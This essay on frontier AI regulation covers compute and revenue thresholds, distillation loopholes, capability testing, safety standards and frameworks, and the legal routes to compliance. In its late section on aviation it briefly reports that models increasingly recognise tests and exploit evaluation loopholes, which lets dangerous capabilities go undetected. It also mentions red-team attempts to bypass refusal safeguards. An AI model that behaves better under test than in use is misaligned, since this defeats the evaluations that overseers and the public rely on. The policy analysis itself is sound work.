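When the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ FLOP as its threshold, no model on the market had reached it. Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, became the first in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's list of publicly known models, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 above the EU threshold and another 22 that might be. Only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above the American one. Both counts are certainly higher today.

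Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high scenario. Its central forecast for 2030 is 235, with 61 in the low scenario and 528 in the high. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028.

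The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly because the largest training runs keep getting larger. Epoch AI's central forecast is that their size will grow 4.6-fold each year. If that holds, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be exceeded almost a hundred times over by the largest run three years later. Maldonado objects that legislators meant to regulate a handful of exceptional systems but will end up regulating hundreds, at great expense to developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

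This objection is a good one if those models turn out to be harmless, but a model does not become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one. If models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help a terrorist make a biological weapon, having 200 of them is a reason to keep the threshold where it is. Regulators would have to raise it only if they learned that models just above it were safe, or if they had too few staff to supervise them all.

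### Does compute still track danger?

A fixed compute threshold may also miss dangerous models, and the evidence for this problem is stronger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models perform better on many tasks when they use more computation at run time. OpenAI's much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Epoch AI thinks its training compute was probably below even the EU threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative rather than measured, but it would take a model from the American threshold to a tenth of the European one.

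Legislators could count run-time compute as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes adding the logarithms of training and run-time compute, each with its own weight. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute would score the same if it used a hundred times as much to answer. But the customer often decides how long a model spends on a question, so the same model could fall below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. A law would have to specify a standard amount of run-time compute or assume the most a customer could plausibly afford.

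Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The small model in the table could learn from the very large one in this way, yet its own training compute is less than a fifth of the EU threshold. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced this provision with California's wording. The change gave developers more consistent rules across the two states but removed the RAISE Act's safeguard against a known loophole.

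Developers also keep finding more efficient ways to train. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

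*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms, so limits on compute may slow this progress. That may be true of discoveries that require large training runs. But the same paper estimates that developing RMSNorm, a technique for stabilising training, took about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is less than a seventy-thousandth of the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a law with that threshold would not slow work on this scale.

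A better defence of compute thresholds is that they only have to serve as a first filter. A company trying to build the world's most capable model will use a great deal of compute as well as every efficient technique it knows. Even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who oppose compute thresholds, expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold legislators set today. The models that fall below it will mostly be smaller ones that are nearly as capable.

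The EU can correct some of these mistakes. A developer above the threshold may rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria including benchmark results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. California's law, according to Maldonado, requires only an annual reassessment. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator for Britain that would oversee the most advanced AI development according to broad principles. This flexibility helps only if officials learn about a dangerous small model in time, and they cannot identify one by counting the operations used to train it.

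### Revenue and cost

The three American states reserve their strictest rules for frontier developers with $500 million or more in annual revenue. This threshold spares firms that would struggle to pay for the lawyers and safety staff needed to comply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a similar reason for using the number of employees as a threshold.

Revenue is almost no guide to how dangerous a model is. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors but had no customers yet would escape the strictest rules if it trained the very large model in the table, while an established company with the same model would not. Because those rules apply only to developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds, the revenue test can only exempt models, including dangerous ones.

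Training cost is a closer measure of the model itself. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP only if the compute cost at least $100 million. New York's law began with a similar minimum, but legislators removed it along with the provision on distillation. A cost threshold adjusts partly on its own, because when the price of computing halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations. This spares the regulator from overseeing many cheap, outdated models, but it also lets developers train increasingly capable models without reaching the threshold.

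### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The obvious way to find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid is to test it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests a threshold based on how well models identify software vulnerabilities. Leading developers already use similar thresholds voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind name capabilities that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. With a good test, a small distilled model would be regulated if it were dangerous, while a large model that could do very little would be exempt.

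Maldonado praises the AI Act for comparing models with the most advanced ones, and wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write and update a capability-based definition. But a model that can help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2029, when it may be too far behind the best models to meet a threshold that moves with them. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to give that novice working instructions, would avoid this problem if people could agree on how to test for that ability.

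Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that laws can currently identify which AI is risky enough to regulate. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and some of those properties may emerge during training, when testing is hardest. If a law imposes duties only on developers who find a danger, it gives developers a reason not to look for one. This problem resembles what Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking", in which a firm lowers its assessed risk by keeping fewer records.

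A compute threshold can remove much of the incentive for developers to stay ignorant of what their models can do. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would have to test it for dangerous capabilities, and the results could determine what else the developer must do. Developers could still run weak tests, so someone would have to set a minimum standard. For models below the threshold, a regulator could order tests when it has specific grounds for suspicion. This would require less testing than covering every model, and would be more reliable than assuming that every small model is safe.

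### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base frontier regulation on the developer. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion, a figure offered only as an illustration, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, also ties coverage to such spending, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

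Ball and Ramakrishnan's main argument is that many risks do not belong to any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or a saboteur might get a job at the company and disable its safety systems. A hundred small models working together might do what none of them could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs seldom change this way after they leave the factory, so approving them one at a time makes more sense.

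Company-based rules also do not have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their existing models, so a law that requires a safety report for every new model has to specify how large a change makes a model new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could instead report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in anything it was training or running, and separately on any major decision in between.

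One objection to a spending threshold is that a developer could avoid it by splitting into several companies that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic. Banking regulators, for example, look at who controls a group of companies. Few firms can afford to work at the frontier, so a sudden split would be easy to notice.

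The claim that a spending threshold would need less updating is weaker. Epoch AI finds that investment in the largest training runs has roughly tripled each year. If research budgets grew at that rate, a firm spending $40 million today would cross the $1 billion line in three years. Even if the leading companies change slowly, their spending grows quickly. A spending threshold would also catch a company that spent $1 billion on models that barely worked.

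The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers who spend far less. Someone who distils a dangerous model for $5 million would fall far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem and admit they have no very good answer. They think society would still need special rules for the leading companies, whose models would pose new dangers first. For the rest, they favour investing heavily in more resilient critical infrastructure, because strict limits on who may possess or use capable models would threaten personal liberty and might fail anyway without close international cooperation.

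## What do AI safety standards require today?

Laws that cover an AI product or its developer leave most of the detail to other documents. For high-risk systems in the EU, the first of these is EN 18286, a European standard on quality management. ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest international standard, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the main American guide. Developers of frontier models can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and they also write their own safety frameworks. Nearly all of these documents prescribe procedures, and very few state how safe the resulting system must be.

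### EN 18286

A quality management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records through which a company controls what it makes. Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one, and EN 18286 sets out what it should contain. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July 2026. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had published the reference to the standard. Publication of the reference brings the presumption of conformity into effect.

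The detailed requirements appear in CEN-CENELEC's draft standard, *prEN 18286* (October 2025). The wording and some clause numbers changed before publication, but *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a summary of the final version by BSI, Britain's national standards body, lists the same subjects. For a firm that sells software for sorting job applications, the draft's main clauses would work roughly as follows.

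| Clause | What the firm must do | Evidence it must keep |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | List the legal requirements that apply to the software and decide how to meet each one | A compliance strategy |
| 5. Management responsibility | Set a quality policy and make a specific role responsible for approving risk controls | A description of roles and powers |
| 6. Planning | Set quality objectives that someone can verify | The objectives and the plan for reaching them |
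| 7. Support | Provide enough competent staff and other resources | Proof of staff competence |
| 8. Product realisation | Manage risks, specify the software, control its data and test it | Test plans, test results and technical documentation |
| 9. Operation and control | Check suppliers, review changes, monitor the software in use and report serious incidents | Supplier checks, monitoring records and incident investigations |
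| 10. Performance evaluation | Review whether the whole system works | Findings and planned changes |

The draft of EN 18286 defines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, also counts customers' expectations. Under the draft, a hiring program that unlawfully rejects older applicants has poor quality even if employers are happy with it.

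Under clause 4, the firm can meet each of the AI Act's essential requirements by following a harmonised standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, some other standard, or a method of its own. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify its choice and supply objective evidence that the software meets the requirement. Companion standards on risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity are meant to supply the technical detail. A firm that follows only EN 18286 has organised itself properly but still has to show that its software is accurate and secure.

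The clause on testing comes closest to a performance standard. Before selling the software, the firm must write test plans that cover its intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The plans must include numerical limits or another verifiable measure of whether the software passes, and they must describe the test conditions well enough for someone to repeat the test. But the firm picks the limits, so one company could pass its software only if it wrongly rejected no more than 2% of qualified applicants, while a competitor could allow 10%. Both would have to defend their limits against the AI Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy, which the draft doesn't define numerically.

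The draft is much more exact about deadlines, so a regulator can easily check whether they were met. A provider must report a serious incident involving critical infrastructure within two days, one involving a death within ten, and any other within fifteen.

Some of the draft's provisions are only recommendations. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. The draft requires the provider to keep its test results, but says only that it "should consider" consulting people whose rights the system may affect. An example attached to this advice calls it "essential" to consult workers about a system for recruiting or managing them, yet a firm could skip the consultation and still conform. Giving staff a confidential way to report concerns is also optional.

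### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, audit itself at planned intervals and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists controls, such as procedures for managing data. The organisation selects the ones it needs and explains why it left out the others. It can then pay an outside body to certify its management system.

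In *EN 18286*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare the standard of that name with ISO/IEC 42001. All three work for BSI, which writes standards and sells certification and training, so they have a commercial interest in both. ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while EN 18286 covers whether each of a provider's AI systems complies with the AI Act from design to retirement. The two overlap heavily on leadership, planning, staff and records, so a company already certified to ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to start again.

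A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 would still have a good deal to add to meet the AI Act's requirements. The standard contains no strategy for complying with the Act and no procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities or otherwise handling them. Companies can select which of its data controls to apply, whereas Article 17 of the Act makes data management compulsory. A company could therefore run its AI department well, hold a valid certificate, and still have no technical file for the hiring software it is about to sell.

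Companies whose products are not high-risk may want an EN 18286 certificate to reassure customers. Naderi and colleagues estimate that auditors could assess about 47% of the clauses for such a company as they stand and another 37% after reinterpreting them. The remaining 16% would lose their content because they depend on legal duties the company does not have. If quality means meeting regulatory requirements, the certificate as a whole may also show very little about a company to which few requirements apply.

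### NIST's framework and its profiles

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is looser than either standard. It groups its advice under four functions. *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a handbook from the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts, applies them to banks and insurers. "Govern" covers policies, accountability and the organisation's risk tolerance. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could affect before building or buying it. "Measure" means testing the system, including for fairness and for performance that deteriorates over time. "Manage" means prioritising risks, treating them and watching for new ones.

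A bank using AI to score loan applicants could follow all four functions and still decide for itself how many creditworthy applicants it is willing to reject. The handbook notes that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule, although regulators' own expectations for testing and monitoring are broadly similar.

NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt its general frameworks to a particular field, and is developing one for critical infrastructure, such as power and water. NIST intends this profile to help operators choose risk management practices and then tell their suppliers what they need from an AI system. NIST's *Concept Note* says the profile should also make developers and vendors more certain of what these customers expect. This could matter a lot because a water company is unlikely to be able to examine how a model was trained, but it can refuse to buy a product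 if the maker won't answer its questions.

Another profile deals with cybersecurity. Farmer and Abutouq's *Cyber AI Profiles* reports that NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, aligned with its existing Cybersecurity Framework. By 2026 the agency's cybersecurity centre was calling it the Cyber Super Intelligence Profile, according to NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile*. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists some of the draft's recommendations. For example, a firm should keep an inventory of its AI models, agents and access keys, along with their permissions, and define in advance its own conditions for "disabling AI autonomy" while it responds to a threat. A firm that lets an AI agent repair its servers should therefore decide beforehand what would make staff take that power away.

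### The EU Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a provider can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act.

The chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory must write a safety and security framework, identify and analyse the systemic risks from its model, and decide whether those risks are acceptable. It must apply safeguards against misuse and theft, and give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before selling it. It must also assign responsibilities within the company, report serious incidents and keep records. Every signatory must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control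 over AI.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and leaves a margin for error. This goes further than EN 18286 because the signatory has to write down its threshold for acceptable risk, although it chooses that threshold itself.

Commitment 8 covers who within a company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a checklist for companies, focuses on the four responsibilities a provider must allocate. Risk oversight goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and risk ownership to the executives who run research and product development. Risk support and monitoring goes to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer. Risk assurance, which means checking that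 the arrangements work and reporting to the board, usually goes to internal auditors. The scheme resembles the "three lines of defence" that Australia's financial regulator expects of banks, with the board's role made explicit.

Suppose that tests two weeks before a launch suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The head of product is responsible for dealing with this risk. The chief risk officer can challenge an optimistic reading of the results, the auditors can check whether staff ran the tests properly, and the board committee can question all of them. Without this division of responsibilities, the person with the most to gain from the launch might be the only one to judge whether it was safe.

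The people with these responsibilities also need resources, including money, staff, information and computing power. Without computing power, a risk team cannot run its own tests and has to rely on the product team's account of the model. The provider must also promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff take a "reasoned and balanced approach to risk". It would be hard to prove that a company had failed to do this.

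### What a developer's safety framework contains

Frontier developers were writing safety frameworks before any law required them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks differ in length and vocabulary, but most follow the same sequence. A developer worried about biological weapons might apply it like this, with invented numbers:

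1. **Name a dangerous capability.** The developer chooses the ability to help someone without scientific training make a dangerous pathogen.
2. **Set a threshold.** It decides that a model is dangerous if novices who use it complete at least twice as many of the necessary steps as novices with only a search engine.
3. **Test the model.** Two groups of novices attempt a harmless substitute task. Those with the search engine complete 5 of its 20 steps, and those with the model complete 12. The model has crossed the threshold.
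4. **Apply safeguards.** The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, filters its answers and protects it from theft. It then hires testers to get around these measures, and requires that no more than 1% of their attempts succeed.
5. **Decide on release.** If the safeguards pass, the developer may release the model. If they fail, it delays the release, restricts who can use the model or stops developing it.

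*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes this as an "if-then" relationship: if a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. It also calls for developers to commit in advance to pausing if the safeguards fall short.

The leading companies use different names for these thresholds. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI used two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needed adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needed them during development too. Google DeepMind called its thresholds "critical capability levels". Anthropic matched capability thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", sets of security and deployment measures that become stricter as models become more dangerous.

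Tests often give a less definite answer than the one in the invented example. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies acted as if the models had crossed the threshold, which is sensible when the harm could be so large.

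But a developer can meet every threshold in its framework without showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use the model for a biological attack, and the safeguards stop 99% of them, so ten get help. If each of the ten has a 0.1% chance of causing an outbreak, the chance of an outbreak is about 1% a year. If society should accept at most 0.01% a year, the safeguards would have to stop 99.99% of these people, which means a hundred times fewer failures. Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough therefore depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the framework may never state.

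### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, tried to measure what the frameworks commit companies to. They scored each of twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each score with quotations and reasons that readers can check.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

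| Area | Median score | Score using the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. Other industries have long known how to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit, and AI companies could copy them. Commitment 8 of the Code requires both, but the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. In risk analysis, even a company that copied everyone's best ideas would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

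Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks hedged important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider". Several judged risk relative to competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their promises. Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

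The exact percentages deserve some caution. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also one of the scorers, so SaferAI was partly judging companies against its own ideal. Someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI would weight the criteria differently. The scores also cover written commitments rather than conduct, so a careless company with a good policy department could outscore a careful one that writes little down. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores apply to the versions available in 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

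None of this accounts for the finding on risk tolerance. Anyone can check whether a document contains a measurable limit, and a company that has one in mind could easily publish it.

### One in a billion

Aviation has a mature performance standard. In Europe and the United States, the maker of a large passenger aircraft must show that no single failure will cause a catastrophe. It must also show that each catastrophic condition its systems could produce is "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

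Officials derived the figure from accident records. Serious accidents had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Officials decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of one system-related accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred potential ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure once per billion hours. The number one hundred was arbitrary, but everyone could see how it was used in the calculation.

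No manufacturer can confirm a failure probability of one in a billion per hour by flying, because even 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead combine the failure rates of parts. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. This calculation is wrong if a single event can disable more than one system. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems at once, and 112 people died.

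The corresponding requirement in the draft of EN 18286 is that the provider choose its own limit for passing a test. Replacing that with a number like aviation's would be difficult for frontier models because there is no long record of accidents to start from. Developers also have no list of the ways a model can fail that they would trust to be nearly complete, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Engineers also can't multiply the failure rates of independent parts. If a developer had three copies of a model check each other's answers, a trick that fools one copy would probably fool all three.

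Even the unit of measurement is unclear, because an hour of using a general-purpose model might involve homework or an attack on a hospital's computers, whereas an hour of flight is much the same for every airliner. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk management standards were written for narrow systems with an identifiable use. Methods of anticipating misuse of frontier models remain immature, because what a model can do depends on the prompts and tools people give it.

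According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability may go undetected before release. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, a 1% failure rate in the laboratory does not set an upper limit on its failure rate after release.

These difficulties do not apply equally to all AI. A program that matches travellers' faces to their passport photographs has a narrow task with right answers, and testers can count its mistakes separately for different groups of people. Standards bodies could set a maximum error rate for it now. Hiring software is harder to test because employers disagree about who is qualified, but testers could still measure whether it treats applications differently when only the applicant's group differs.

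### Should process standards come first?

Process standards can produce the evidence needed to set performance standards, which is the best argument for starting with them. Officials could derive the one-in-a-billion limit because they had records of accidents and flight hours. EN 18286 requires providers to log what their systems do, investigate serious incidents and keep test results. After some years, regulators may know from these records how often hiring software goes wrong and what error rate a competent company can achieve.

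Setting a numerical pass mark too early can also do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon may entrench measures that do not work and waiting may leave people unprotected. If a standard required models to refuse 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests, developers would train them on similar requests. Most models would soon pass, and regulators would learn little about how they respond to requests that were not on the list. A duty to look for new attacks and respond to them is less precise but also less likely to become obsolete.

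A process standard lets a firm decide how much risk it imposes on other people, so a firm whose limits are far too lax can get the same certificate as a stricter competitor. Companies may also come to prefer this arrangement and resist later attempts to replace it with numerical limits.

The argument from evidence is also much weaker for catastrophic risks. The aviation industry learned from crashes, each of which was terrible but limited. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from frontier AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from them and try again.

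Process standards are a reasonable place to start for hiring software, credit scoring and other systems whose mistakes are fairly common and mostly correctable. They are also useful for frontier models, but there someone also has to state, before good data exist, how much risk is tolerable. The 0.01% a year in the earlier example would be a judgement about what society should accept, and it could not be derived from better tests.

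Regulators could usefully require firms to publish the numerical limits they already use, without setting any themselves. EN 18286 requires providers to have test limits, and the Code requires developers to define risk tiers. If those figures were public, people could see, for example, that the maker of one hiring program accepts a 2% error rate while another accepts 10%, and could ask the second company why. Developers of frontier models would have to state what chance of disaster they accept, or say that they have not decided.

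## By what legal routes can compliance be required?

A company can legally ignore ISO/IEC 42001, because a standard binds a company only when someone attaches a consequence to ignoring it. Governments have four main ways of doing so. They can make a named standard compulsory, accept compliance with a standard as initial proof that a product is lawful, require developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, or keep a product off the market until an official approves it. They can also reward compliance with contracts, protection from lawsuits or exemption from other laws. The four methods differ in where they place the burden of proof, which often matters more than how strict the written requirement looks.

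### Making a named standard compulsory

The United States regulates toys by naming a standard in law. ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a toy safety standard called ASTM F963, which covers hazards such as sharp edges and magnets small enough for a child to swallow. Compliance was voluntary until 2008, when Congress made it mandatory after a run of recalls over lead paint. The maker or importer must have an accredited laboratory test the toy, and must then certify that it passed. The regulator can stop the sale of a toy by showing that it fails the standard, without having to show that it has hurt anyone.

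Lawyers call this technique incorporation by reference. A federal agency that uses it normally has to name a particular edition, so that a private committee cannot change the law by revising its own document. Congress made an exception for toys. When ASTM revises its toy safety standard, the new version becomes binding 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the Commission decides within 90 days that the revision does not make toys safer. This keeps the rules current but gives ASTM's committee power over the law.

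China has made at least one AI standard compulsory. Chinese national standards are prefixed GB if mandatory and GB/T if recommended. GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025, specifies how companies must label AI-generated content. In an image, the letters of the visible label must be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side, which an inspector could check by measuring.

China's standard on the security of generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, is only recommended, but such documents can carry more weight in practice. Companies must register most public chatbots with the authorities, and officials relied on a 2024 forerunner of this standard when they assessed applications. Under the forerunner, a chatbot had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These thresholds are much closer to a performance standard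 than anything in EN 18286. The list of forbidden content began with violations of "core socialist values", so a chatbot could fail for discussing politics frankly as well as for giving dangerous information, such as how to make a bomb.

Requiring compliance by law works best for requirements that an inspector can check quickly, such as the size of a label. It does much less for safety when a standard prescribes a process, because a firm can follow every procedure and still sell bad software. It also leaves no room for better methods. A toymaker who invents a more reliable test for dangerous magnets still has to pass ASTM's test.

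### From legal requirement to CE marking

The EU's presumption of conformity lets firms comply by methods other than following the standards. Suppose a firm wants to sell software for sorting job applications in 2028, when the AI Act's rules for such systems will be in force. It starts with the legal requirements that people can oversee the software effectively and that the data have "appropriate statistical properties". Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act leaves the firm to judge what these phrases mean for its product.

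A harmonised standard can replace some of that judgement with a test. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that software for evaluating job applicants might need further investigation if its scores consistently differed by 20% between groups such as men and women. A firm whose software gave men an average score of 75 and women 58, a gap of 23%, would then know that it had to investigate. But the standard-setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to choose such thresholds, because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret the law on fundamental rights. Pouget and Zuhdi therefore wanted the Commission to consider setting them. The Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications" where suitable standards are missing, and a firm that follows them gets the same presumption.

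The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A firm that follows EN 18286 must still prove on its own that its software is accurate and fair, until the Official Journal cites standards on those subjects.

Next, the firm must complete a conformity assessment. For hiring software, it does this itself, without outside approval, by checking its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. The firm then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the claim, and keeps the declaration and the documentation for ten years. It registers the software in an EU database and adds the CE marking. It can then sell the software in every member state. If it later makes a substantial change, it must repeat the assessment.

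A firm that ignores the harmonised standards must also describe in detail how its own solutions meet each requirement. If it has invented its own measure of fairness, for example, it must explain why the measure is good, what data it used and what the results were, and an official may disagree. For some products, such as facial recognition systems, the maker may assess its own product only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. If it has not, or if no such standards exist, an independent organisation must do the assessment.

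After the software goes on sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and, if that is not enough, test the product. Suppose an authority finds that the software wrongly rejects 45% of qualified applicants with a speech impairment. Following the standard gives the firm a presumption of compliance, but the authority can rebut it by showing that the software breaches the Act. The authority can then order the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the software, usually within 15 working days. It can also demand action over a system that complies fully with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

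### The Code of Practice gives no presumption

No harmonised standard yet exists for general-purpose models, but their developers can use the Code of Practice instead. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties until a harmonised standard is available. Only compliance with the harmonised standard will give the provider a presumption of conformity. Following the Code provides evidence of compliance, and the Commission can decide how much weight to give that evidence.

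Suppose criminals use a signatory's model to break into a hospital network. The developer shows that it carried out all ten commitments in the safety chapter, including setting its own risk tiers and keeping the model within them. The Commission could still conclude that the tiers were too lenient and that the developer had failed to reduce systemic risk as the Act requires. If following the Code created a presumption of conformity, the Commission would have to start by assuming that the developer had complied with the Act. The EU was right to withhold that presumption, because the Code lets developers choose their own thresholds for acceptable risk. Officials would have had to presume that thresholds they had never seen were good enough.

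Developers may also refuse to sign, as Meta did in July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that stays outside the Code must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of complying, much as a firm must if it ignores a harmonised standard. The Commission has also warned that such developers may receive more requests for information.

Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself illegal, but the developer loses its main evidence of compliance. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the Act's rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

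### Holding developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 requires any developer above both the compute and revenue thresholds to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects its models from theft and takes account of national and international standards. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. A developer that violates its own framework breaks state law, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty.

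New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given the state its own standard to enforce, but later amendments removed it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

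Many campaigners think this lets companies assess themselves. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on the safety of their products. They asked for mandatory standards set by the government and for independent evaluations. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks, they found that few contained a measurable limit on risk, which fits the campaigners' concern.

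The usual reply is that SB 53 at least makes promises enforceable. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, adds that companies hold much of the technical expertise. On this view, the way to resolve the evidence dilemma is to let companies choose their methods and disclose their evidence, while officials check the companies' claims.

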